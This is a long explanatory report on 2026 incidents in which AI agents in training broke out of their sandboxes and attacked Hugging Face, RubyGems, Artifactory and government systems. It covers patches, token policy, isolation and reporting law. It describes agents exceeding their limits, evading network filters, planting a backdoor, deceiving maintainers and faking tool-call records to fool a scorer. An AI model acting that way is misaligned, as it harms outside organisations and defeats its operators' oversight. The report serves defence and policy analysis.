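Severity ratings can understate the danger of flaws used together. JFrog rates the image-cache flaw as medium, but OpenAI found that it let an agent replace a trusted program in the cache with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. In a similar example from Pixee, a flaw in file access and a signing key left on disk are each rated medium, but together they let an attacker forge an administrator's token. Pixee sells a tool for finding such combinations, but the events at OpenAI support its argument.

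JFrog made a more general fix on 5 September by disabling remote plugin installation by default. In June, agents had used plugins to turn administrator access into the ability to run commands. The new default limits what an intruder can do after getting in through another unknown flaw, but it does not stop anyone from becoming an administrator.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". This is hard to reconcile with the release dates, since the token fix came 19 days after agents first used the flaw and the image-cache fix came in August. JFrog may have given OpenAI early patches, or may be counting from a later event. OpenAI blocked the known routes within about a day of the alert on 5 July, but that was a temporary measure, and the agents got around it.

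Artifactory is mainly a commercial product, although JFrog has long offered a limited open-source edition. The full product also contains open-source components, including the Apache Tomcat web server and OpenJDK, which runs Java programs. JFrog lists the July flaws by version, not by edition, so it is unclear how many affect the open-source edition. Customers of the full product normally can't repair its closed code and have to wait for JFrog to fix it.

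JFrog has since made less information public. It moved its detailed release notes behind a customer login, and on 26 October it announced fixes for several high-severity flaws without describing them. This gives customers time to upgrade before attackers learn the details, although attackers can still compare the old and new versions to work out what changed. It also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how urgent an upgrade is.

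### Repairs at Hugging Face, RubyGems and RubyDoc

Hugging Face could repair its service without waiting for users to install anything. In its 16 July disclosure, the company said it had closed two ways an uploaded dataset could make a worker run code. One involved a dataset loader that accepted code from outside, and the other was template injection, in which software treats part of a text template as instructions. The company also tightened the rules on which programs can start in its clusters.

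OpenAI's account includes two other flaws in dataset processing. One let a dataset make a worker return its private files, which is how the agents got their first secrets. The other exposed part of a worker's memory. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention either flaw separately, so it's unclear from the disclosure when the company fixed them.

The disclosure also describes no changes to the open-source libraries that read the datasets. A feature that lets one data file refer to another is useful on a researcher's own computer but dangerous when a server with valuable credentials opens a stranger's file, so the repair may belong in the service rather than in the libraries. But other companies that process uploads with the same libraries could have the same weakness, and a repair inside Hugging Face would not give them a CVE or a new version to install.

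RubyGems patched the flaw that the agents used in trying to get API keys only after other people found it in July. The registry had held evidence of the flaw for about two months, in packages it had removed as spam. OpenAI could have used the agents' transcripts to report the flaw, but its staff had apparently not yet connected the packages with their own agents.

What changed at RubyDoc is less clear. A service that builds documentation from strangers' packages may have to run some of their code. Running each build in a sandbox without internet access can reduce the risk from that code, and would also have stopped the agents from using the servers to fetch council web pages.

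### An unknown flaw at MONAI Label

Attackers were the first to find a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for marking up medical images. The tool's critical advisory of 18 November 2026 followed the human-directed Cairn campaign against East Asian universities. Amazon's account describes the software only as an open-source medical imaging application, which appears to be MONAI Label.

The campaign started on 8 September. Help Net Security reports that the agents spent about 16 hours on a database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, without success. They then turned to the imaging application, which had a path traversal flaw that let an uploaded file land outside its intended folder. The agents went from mapping the application's functions to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The attacker probably used the same flaw at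 a second university.

The advisory came ten weeks after the campaign began. That time included Amazon's work to discover the attack and find out how it happened, as well as the maintainers' work to fix the flaw. Amazon was able to investigate because the attackers had left a Cairn control panel open to the internet without a password. If they had secured the panel, the maintainers might have learned of the flaw much later.

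A report that does arrive can still go unanswered, as happened in an earlier case involving MONAI, the library on which MONAI Label is built. DevGuard's *GHSA-rghg-q7wp-9767* (2026) reproduces the MONAI advisory, which includes a message from JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security. JPCERT/CC was resending its report after getting no reply to its submissions of 5 February and 11 March. The advisory appeared on 18 August, 194 days after the first submission.

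That flaw let an attacker run commands and scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Nothing suggests that agents found it, and the maintainers' silence might have had a simple cause, such as an unread mailbox. MONAI began as a collaboration between Nvidia and King's College London. If its maintainers can miss two reports from a national centre, smaller projects will probably miss some too.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

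The work of reporting and patching flaws can grow quickly. JFrog's advisory page lists 43 Artifactory advisories published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026.

Agents may not have found all 43 flaws. JFrog may have found some by examining its code more carefully after the intrusion, and it had already fixed some of them. One of the July advisories, for example, covers a flaw repaired in a version released before 26 May. But even if agents found only a few, their attacks seem to have led to a lot of other work.

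Disclosures have also risen at vendors other than JFrog, by as much as 563% for some, according to VulnCheck data reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. VulnCheck is a security company. Its figure is the top of a range, so it is a poor guide to the increase at a typical vendor, and it doesn't separate flaws found by AI from the rest.

More reports help only if they are accurate and someone has time to act on them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, largely because people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. A false report can take as long to check as a true one because maintainers must try to reproduce the flaw before rejecting it.

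Accurate reports can overwhelm maintainers too. According to theluckystrike's *Security Research Ops*, a bug hunter's working log, the company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI-assisted research was producing reports faster than maintainers could fix the flaws. The program pays people who find flaws in open-source software. Its reward for a critical flaw reportedly fell from $9,250 to $2,257, and for a medium one from $1,843 to $297. The log is weaker evidence than a statement from HackerOne would be.

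Finders can also be impatient. The log lists five reports to open-source AI projects as stalled, with no response from the maintainers, after only three to eight days. JFrog took nine days to release its first Artifactory fix even with a paid security team, and volunteer maintainers may have other jobs that delay their replies.

Incomplete fixes lead to further reports. The maintainers of BentoML, an open-source tool for running AI models, had to fix one flaw, then a way to bypass that fix, then a related flaw in another setting. Someone who finds a flaw can use an agent to quickly search the rest of the code for the same mistake. This is useful if they report every instance together, but it adds to the maintainers' work if they submit each one as a separate claim for a reward.

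Some programmes try to reduce this work by supplying a patch with the report. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for those. This suggests that the systems were better at finding flaws than at repairing them.

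Someone still has to review each patch. The agent that tried to plant a backdoor in a GitHub project in July attached it to a genuine bug fix, so maintainers can't assume a patch is safe just because it fixes a bug. Paying maintainers to review patches would help with both honest and malicious ones, whereas larger rewards for finding flaws would mostly bring in more reports.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

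JFrog argues that AI models will help defenders find and remove flaws before attackers can use them, provided vendors react immediately. JFrog sells software for managing this process and was responding to an embarrassing set of flaws, so it had an incentive to be optimistic. Its argument still has some force, because one good fix can protect every customer who installs it, and an attacker can use a flaw only until its targets are patched.

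Defenders can also look for flaws deliberately. Pixee reports that the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine run by QEMU, an open-source program. It escaped three times, the last time through previously unknown flaws it found itself. Since the July intrusion, OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses. If people run such tests in a sealed environment and report the results, maintainers can learn of a flaw before it harms anyone.

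According to Pixee, Manifold Security found eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, and four were still unpatched on 1 September. The developers of these agents work in a young, well-funded industry and should find it easier than most to release a quick update.

Attackers don't have to wait for maintainers or users. In the Cairn campaigns studied by the security company NorForge, only about one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took almost 23 hours on average. An operator can start hundreds of tasks and needs only a few to work, so the low success rate matters less than it would for a human team. Gambit Security linked another campaign, which used Cairn and two other harnesses, to break-ins at at least 27 companies and the theft of more than 600,000 payment-card records.

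Most of these attacks probably did not depend on new discoveries. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 studied 25 Cairn operations, ten of which led to a breach, and found that the agents mostly used weak passwords, ways around login checks and old flaws. Defenders can fix such problems without an advanced model of their own, but Gambit argues that fast patching is no longer enough and that companies should also prove they can restore essential systems during an attack.

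JFrog's claim is most convincing for its cloud service, where JFrog can both repair a flaw and update every affected server. It is weaker for software that customers run themselves, and weakest for a project whose maintainers may not see the report. JFrog could test its claim by publishing how many self-hosted servers still lacked the 28 August fix when the attacks began.

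## How have open platforms and open-source tools changed access?

The agents that reached Hugging Face exploited flaws, but they also used working credentials, ordinary user accounts and an internal server that OpenAI had given them access to, which patches do little to prevent. During 2025 and 2026, package registries, project maintainers and sandbox developers changed who may publish, how long a credential lasts and what an agent can contact. They designed many of these changes to stop human spammers and thieves, so the changes only partly address what the agents did.

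### Fourteen tokens in a public dataset

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face tokens, 14 by OpenAI's count, in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Anyone who opened the dataset could have used the tokens that still worked.

Scanning programs search public files for access tokens. GitGuardian's *hugging face user access token*, which documents one commercial scanner, gives a rate of 114 tokens per million commits (saved changes to a project's files). The scanner queries Hugging Face for the token's account to check whether the token still works, and can then have it revoked.

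Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that anyone who finds a stranger's token can revoke it immediately by submitting it to a public service, without the owner's login. The service emails the owner and accepts many tokens in one request. It gives the same reply whether or not a token exists, so a thief can't use it to find out which tokens are live.

If someone had scanned the dataset and submitted the tokens before 10 July, the agents could not have used those accounts. They might still have found other exposed tokens, since agents in an unrelated run had come across six in May. Scanning also would not have fixed the workers that leaked secrets when they opened a malicious dataset.

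Hugging Face already knew that its users leaked tokens. In late 2023, a security start-up found more than 1,600 exposed tokens, according to SecurityWeek. In 2024, Hugging Face said it had expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. That system either did not cover the dataset or missed the tokens in it.

Expiry dates limit the damage when a scanner misses an exposed token. Without one, the token works until someone notices the exposure and revokes it. If a token lasts *L* days and its owner is equally likely to expose it at any point in that time, it stays usable for an average of *L*/2 days after the exposure. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and half an hour for a one-hour token.

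A token's permissions also matter. Hugging Face's older "write" tokens let the holder change every repository the owner can change, while its fine-grained tokens can be limited to a single model. An agent holding a token limited to one model would have had trouble using it to upload a new dataset. In 2024 Hugging Face planned to retire the older kinds "in the near future", but its guide still lists them as an option and describes no automatic expiry. Organisations on paid plans can refuse the older tokens.

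On 14 July, the day after it cut off the agents, Hugging Face introduced ready-made sets of permissions for access tokens (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). These presets make it easier to create a token with limited permissions, although one of them is "Full Access". The one-day gap suggests that Hugging Face was already working on the feature.

### Credentials issued for one job

A project that publishes automatically used to need a token stored with its build service, the system that tests and packages its code. A careless script or log could expose that token. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one:

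1. The maintainer tells the registry which project and workflow may publish.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed statement identifying it.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares the statement with the maintainer's instructions.
4. If they match, the registry issues a token that soon expires.

Hugging Face added this on 8 June 2026, after PyPI, npm and RubyGems, according to its *Changelog*. Four days later it introduced service accounts, which belong to an organisation and accept only fine-grained tokens. A leaked service token therefore exposes one workflow's permissions rather than everything an employee can reach.

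Trusted publishing would have kept any tokens that came from automated workflows out of that public dataset. It does less for people who work from a laptop or an online notebook. It also depends on the project's code being free of malicious changes. If the maintainer in the UK institute's July case had merged the agent's backdoor, the project's own workflow could have published it with a valid short-lived token.

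In December 2025 GitHub, which runs npm, revoked npm's "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date. It now limits new tokens that can publish packages to 90 days. These changes mean that credentials forgotten in old files eventually stop working, but they don't help much against a thief who steals a fresh token and publishes a malicious version of a package the same day.

RubyGems revoked all its legacy API keys after a leak. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the site's content delivery network could cache one user's key and serve it to the next visitor who had not logged in. This appears to be the flaw that agents tried to use on 12 May, because both accounts describe an attack that depended on the user's software version and on a particular delivery server. RubyGems also fixed the caching. Revoking the keys disabled any that had been stolen unnoticed, but legitimate users had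 to create new ones.

GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announces a more selective way for organisations to revoke credentials. Since August, administrators have been able to revoke every personal access token, for example, while leaving SSH keys alone. This is useful when investigators don't yet know everything an intruder stole, as happened at Hugging Face, though bulk revocation would have helped there only after someone had noticed the intrusion.

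Hugging Face now renews its administrators' tokens more often, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. In July, about 19 hours passed between the first disclosure of a worker's secrets and the agents' entry into the clusters. A credential that lasted an hour would have expired before then. But the agents could have repeated the disclosure to get a new one, so shorter lifetimes work best combined with fixing the flaw that exposed the secrets.

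Hugging Face's *Changelog* also lists passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password. Passkeys protect accounts from stolen passwords, but the agents had tokens, so they did not need to sign in.

### New accounts and new packages

Short-lived tokens don't stop an agent that opens its own account. After the flood in May, RubyGems worked with Fastly, the company that delivers its site, on firewall rules and stricter limits on how quickly visitors could create accounts (Cybersecurity Help). Such limits would have slowed a campaign that was opening an account every two or three minutes, but agents could still have used the accounts they had already opened.

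Agents could still publish packages after RubyGems reopened registration, but they published far fewer. The limits may have prevented a second large flood, but the training task may also have changed.

PyPI dealt with a similar problem a year earlier, when spammers created more than 250 accounts and published more than 1,500 projects (*Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations*, 2025). PyPI disabled the accounts and blocked new registrations from inbox.ru, the email domain the spammers had used. It already rejected addresses from a public list of disposable email services.

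These rules make each account harder to get, which matters most to someone who needs hundreds. Claude Mythos 5 went to considerable trouble to open the single account it needed for its malicious package. A barrier that stops most spammers may not stop an agent with a large budget and no other tasks. The inbox.ru ban also affects people who have used that email service honestly for years.

Another option is to wait before installing new packages. PyPI, npm and RubyGems normally make a package available as soon as someone publishes it, but some installation tools can be set to ignore new releases for a while. In September 2025, pnpm, a popular installer for npm packages, added a setting for the minimum age of a release. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, so a one-day wait would have protected the ordinary computers among the 15 systems that ran it. It would not have protected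 the security company's scanner, which was meant to examine new packages promptly.

A delay in users' installers would not have stopped the RubyGems flood, because the agents were using the registry for storage and collecting their own packages. A delay at RubyDoc would have been more useful because the registry might have removed the packages before RubyDoc ran their code.

Hugging Face also lets owners gate datasets, so that users must request access, which the owner can grant automatically or case by case. In July, agents requested access to gated datasets through strangers' accounts, and a few succeeded. Careful owners might have refused these requests, but gating no longer mattered once agents had production credentials that could read private data.

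The stricter cluster rules that Hugging Face announced in July apply later in an intrusion. Such rules control which programs a cluster will start and what each may access. They could have blocked the programs that agents started in two clusters on 12 July. At least one of those programs had access to the underlying machine's files and network. The rules would not have prevented the first theft of secrets, because the agents obtained those from a program that was supposed to be running.

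### What projects ask of contributors

Registries control who can publish a package, but maintainers decide whose changes go into a project. Many maintainers have tightened their rules since 2024, mostly because they were receiving more AI-written code than they had time to review, and few of these rules were written to address intrusions.

Some projects ban AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024. QEMU, which runs virtual machines, followed in June 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and QEMU's developers banned AI-written code mainly because they thought its legal status was unclear. These bans depend on honesty because no reliable test can identify AI-written code. They can reduce submissions from people who follow rules, but an agent that deceives maintainers, for example by inventing a second person to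 praise its work, is unlikely to disclose that AI wrote the code.

Other projects accept AI assistance if a person takes responsibility for it. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in Python, had such a rule when an agent proposed a change in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, partly because the project had set the task aside for people learning to contribute. The rule kept the code out, but it didn't stop the agent from then publishing a blog post that attacked him as a prejudiced gatekeeper.

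Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, took a different approach that month with Vouch, an open-source tool that keeps a list of people a project trusts. If a project chooses to enforce the list, the tool closes pull requests from anyone not on it. Trusted members can vouch for newcomers or denounce bad actors, and projects can use one another's lists.

Vouching would have made the attempted backdoor in the UK institute's case much harder. The agent's account was new to the project, so the tool would have closed its pull request before the maintainer spent any time on it. The second false account could not have helped, since an endorsement from a stranger does not count.

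An agent could still gain access by building trust over time. In the institute's later simulation, GPT-6 Astra sent harmless contributions first to gain a reviewer's trust. People have used the same approach. Before a backdoor was found in the compression tool XZ Utils in March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to it for more than two years and become a maintainer. If projects shared lists of trusted people, one project's mistake in trusting someone would spread to others.

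A simpler response is to close a project to outside changes. In January 2026, the drawing library tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders, and described the policy as temporary. The next month, GitHub added settings that let any project limit pull requests to its collaborators or turn them off. SQLite, a database used in most phones, has long published its code while accepting almost no outside contributions, so a project can work this way if it has paid developers.

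Open access is riskier for projects that depend on volunteers. Jazzband was a group of Python projects that anyone could join, and every member could change the code. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would wind down. One reason he gave was the flood of AI-generated submissions, which made open membership too risky because a new member could be any person or AI agent.

None of these rules covers every route to a project's users. The agent in the UK institute's test also tried to get developers to run files it sent them directly, which closing pull requests would not have stopped.

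### Separating an agent from its machine

Maintainers and registries see an agent only after it has reached them. Its operator can stop it earlier with a sandbox, and open-source developers maintain several kinds. These differ mainly in how much of the computer, particularly the kernel, the agent shares with other software. The kernel controls files, memory and devices.

| Isolation | How it works | What could let an agent out |
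|---|---|---|
| Container | The agent has its own view of files, processes and networks but shares the host's kernel | A kernel flaw, or a container with too many permissions |
| Kernel-level restrictions | The host's kernel refuses certain actions by the agent's program, such as reading a private folder | A kernel flaw, or a rule that permits too much |
| Substitute kernel | A separate program handles most of the agent's requests to the kernel | A flaw in that program, followed by one in the host |
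| Virtual machine | The agent has its own kernel on simulated hardware | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware |

Containers start quickly and use little memory, so developers can run thousands of them cheaply. But they are a weaker barrier than virtual machines against an agent skilled at hacking. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a public Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the host machine. An agent in a virtual machine could have used the same flaw, but it would have taken over only the virtual machine's own kernel.

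Google's gVisor provides a substitute kernel, while Amazon's Firecracker and the Kata Containers project run small virtual machines that start almost as quickly as containers. All three are open source. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime also provide open-source sandboxes, which use kernel-level restrictions. These suit a developer's laptop, where the agent needs some of the user's real files and starting a full virtual machine would be inconvenient.

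Virtual machines can fail too. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from QEMU three times in Trail of Bits' tests. But multiple layers of security can limit the damage. On 9 July, an agent took over its virtual machine, but OpenAI's network rules stopped it from connecting directly to the internet.

### Denying outbound access by default

Isolating an agent protects the host machine but doesn't protect the rest of the internet. An agent inside a perfect virtual machine can still attack a stranger's website if the network lets its requests out. In July, the UK institute's agents tried to put malicious code into a real project without ever leaving their sandboxes.

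An operator can block known dangerous addresses or allow only a short list of approved ones. The short list is safer because nobody can name in advance every service an agent might misuse. In July, agents relayed requests through a screenshot service and a tool for testing web requests, which few people would have listed as dangerous.

Early versions of Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime failed to block the network when the user listed no permitted sites. Someone who chose this setting, the strictest one, could therefore have been running an agent with open internet access. A simple test from inside the sandbox would have revealed the flaw, which Anthropic fixed in late 2025.

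A list of permitted sites also needs rules about what agents can do on each site. If the institute had allowed access only to GitHub so that agents could download tools, the agents could still have opened accounts and posted code there. A proxy that allowed downloads but blocked uploads would have been more effective.

A shared internal service can let agents bypass both network rules and sandbox isolation. OpenAI's Artifactory server made outside requests on the agents' behalf and let agents in separate sandboxes exchange notes.

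A safer package service would contain only copies that staff had approved in advance. It would accept no uploads from agents and have no outside connection. Researchers would have to wait when a task needed an unusual package, which is a drawback in an environment that runs many different tasks. OpenAI's original design avoided that delay by fetching packages when agents requested them.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research systems

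On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring all workloads in the affected research environment to run in small virtual machines. It blocked the environment's access to the Artifactory server and later removed the server from the environment. It also greatly reduced connections to WebCache, its filtered web service.

OpenAI's longer-term plan, published in August, addresses both isolation and the shared server. High-risk workloads must run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, one around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI says these workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Some can use saved web content, while other research workloads need case-by-case approval, including for fetching live pages.

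Saved content is a good compromise if agents can only read it. WebCache allowed more than its name suggested, and in May agents sent write requests and strangers' tokens through it. OpenAI promises to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that agents could use to get around the sandbox.

OpenAI also wants to stop agents from changing the network boundary. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to a company's servers. This could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. Rules on outgoing traffic would not have prevented that, so OpenAI blocked the creation of such public entry points and placed independent firewalls outside the workloads' control.

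These measures resemble what open-source sandboxes already offer, but OpenAI can enforce them across a whole cluster and pay people to test them. It also plans to have its models regularly look for gaps. An agent in training showed the need for this on 20 September, when it got past one of OpenAI's network filters. OpenAI had said in August that parts of the plan were unfinished, so the new layers may have failed or may not yet have covered that run.

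### Permissions for connected tools

Agents increasingly reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. It lets developers connect a model to a calendar, a code repository or a company database without writing a separate connection for every model. Each connection could give an agent more access than its operator intended.

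MCP's authorization rules for services reached over the web use OAuth, a common system that lets people give an application limited access without sharing a password. Since June 2025, an agent's software has had to specify which service it wants a token for. The service must reject tokens issued for other services, and it must not pass the agent's token to another service. A token for a calendar therefore shouldn't open a file store, even if a faulty or malicious service obtains it.

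However, the protocol makes authorization optional. Tools that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from local settings, which an agent with a command line may be able to read. The rules also cover only connections that go through MCP. In July the agents could send exposed tokens directly to Hugging Face, so stricter MCP services would not have stopped them.

Giving each token one narrow purpose would have helped at OpenAI. If the shared Artifactory credential had allowed downloads but not uploads, agents could not have used it to leave notes in May. In July, they found a part of the server that needed no login, so OpenAI would have had to close that as well.

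### What stricter access costs

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open AI platforms to restrict access. She said on a TechCrunch podcast that the openness that makes a community a target also makes it unique. According to Clubic, platforms might allow only verified members to publish models and might review developers' profiles before giving them access to certain features. Both measures would make participation harder for independent researchers and hobbyists.

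Human attackers also target open AI tools and platforms. In October, intruders took API keys that developers had stored with OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, and some of the developers were billed for requests they had not made. At Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, intruders viewed billing information and some customers' unfinished models. Wiz, a security company, counts at least nine AI development platforms that reported break-ins that month.

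Zach Steindler, who works on supply-chain security at GitHub, replied that platforms can improve security without restricting contributors' access. GitHub's changes to npm support his view. Maintainers who use trusted publishing set it up once and no longer have to manage a secret, and anyone can still open an account. The burden is greater for maintainers who publish by hand and have to renew a token every 90 days, or who use a build service that the registry doesn't support.

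But short-lived credentials only address theft. The agents that flooded RubyGems, published malware on PyPI and proposed a backdoor on GitHub used accounts they had opened themselves. To stop this, platforms have to limit what new accounts can do, which will also restrict honest newcomers. Solaiman's concern is therefore more convincing for new contributors than for established ones. Hugging Face is expanding its monitoring to avoid screening users, but she points out that not every platform can afford to do this.

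There is little sign so far that Hugging Face has become less open. According to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*, the amount of data uploaded to its library rose 58% in the two weeks after the attack. The figure comes from a chart posted by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who was campaigning for open-source AI at the time. A few very large uploads could account for much of the increase, so the number of new contributors would be a better measure.

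Delangue's campaign also concerns whether anyone should be able to download AI models, which is a separate question from who can upload them to a platform. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that some models are too dangerous to release for anyone to download, while Hugging Face and Nvidia argue that a few companies should not control AI. A platform could host open models and still screen everyone who uploads one, or let anyone upload but refuse to host particular models.

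Platforms can avoid some of the trade-off by limiting what an upload can reach instead of who can send it. Hugging Face's worker machines held production credentials while they opened files from strangers. If they had held no credentials worth stealing, the first malicious dataset would have given the agents very little, and honest users could have kept uploading as before.

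## Who must be told, who investigates and who is liable?

Developers hold the transcripts of their agents' runs, so they can learn of an intrusion that the system's owner has missed. As of December 2026, few laws require developers to tell the owner.

### How long the news took

| Case | When it happened | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 5 May | September, according to people cited by Reuters | The flood on 12 May, its source in September | The flood on 12 May, its source on 11 September |
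| Medicare portal, Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | Late September |
| Hugging Face | First secrets taken on 11 July | 20 July | The intrusion by about 13 July, its source on 20 July | The intrusion on 16 July, its source on 21 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October |

Most of these delays came before the developer knew what its agents had done. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part in the Hugging Face theft and contacted Hugging Face the same day. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the access to the portal within 55 days, and OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell the portal's owner, Services Australia.

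Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff saw the matter as technical, so they looked for a technical contact instead of telling ministers.

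OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without OpenAI's message.

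OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, after agents' internet use during training triggered an alarm. This is only one case, and the evidence is OpenAI's own account. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is still reviewing runs dating back to November 2025, so some organisations will learn of old incidents even later than Services Australia did.

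The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police came from an Anthropic model in a test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. When Anthropic widened its search of past runs, it looked for break-ins. The agent had filled in a public form without breaking into anything, which may be why the tip did not turn up sooner.

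### What the notification laws cover

Data-breach laws apply however the intruder got in, so they cover a breach by an agent in a test, but they mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that organisation has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. American states have similar laws, usually limited to listed kinds of personal information. If an agent copied the details of a registry's users, the registry might therefore have to notify them, but nothing in these laws would make the agent's developer notify the registry. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported that its review had found no access to personal information, so these laws might not have applied.

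The EU AI Act has two sets of duties to report serious incidents. One covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed the rules for these until December 2027 at the earliest. The other already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

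It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face intrusion meets that definition. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that goes further and calls for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model to be reported within days. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. That exemption might cover the research model that carried out most of the July intrusion, but it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Under both the Act and the code, the report would go to officials, not to the owner of the breached system.

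In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined all three laws shortly after the Hugging Face disclosure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident.

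The three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth does not require harm, but it has three conditions:

- The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
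- The way it did so shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A test is therefore not automatically exempt. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skill, not an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the second condition is arguably met. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had faked the record of a tool call. These were small trials of a method meant to fool an automatic scorer. Whether a scorer counts as "monitoring" is debatable, but the case for deception is now stronger. The third condition remains the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

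Even a report the laws required would contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also object that the laws make deception a condition for reporting, because an official often cannot tell whether an agent deceived its developer without an investigation that might start with the report. They recommend a lower threshold for reporting, with a brief notice first and the details later.

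### Washington's new reporting rules

The White House tried to fill part of this gap in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live government form during testing. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays Axios' report that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No statute backs this warning, so its force is more political than legal.

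Federal guidance published in mid-October is voluntary but fits these cases much better than the state laws do. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the developer is affected, but it excludes attacks that an adversary directs through prompt injection. The guidance also covers near-misses, which would include OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

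Under this guidance, developers share information with three federal agencies: the National Security Agency, CISA, and NIST, which sets technical standards. The reporting standards were still being prepared on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell a volunteer-run registry that its agents had reached the registry's systems. Arnold and Llerena would let governments pass reports on to vulnerable companies, but a direct duty to notify the owner would be quicker. That duty would also need a rule about how to reach the owner. Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre, took a day and a half to read its email, and a registry with a few volunteers could easily take longer.

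### Whether a crime needs someone who meant it

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Parts of the law also punish reckless or unintended damage, but only if the access was intentional. In the Hugging Face case, lack of authorization is easier to show than intent. Nobody had allowed the agents into the company's production systems, but OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, and its staff did not know the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

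Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reports. That helps OpenAI's reputation more than its legal defence, because the law does not generally require malice. For example, a person who breaks into a server out of curiosity has still accessed it intentionally.

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab" (Schneier on Security). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in November 1988 that disabled thousands of computers. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access.

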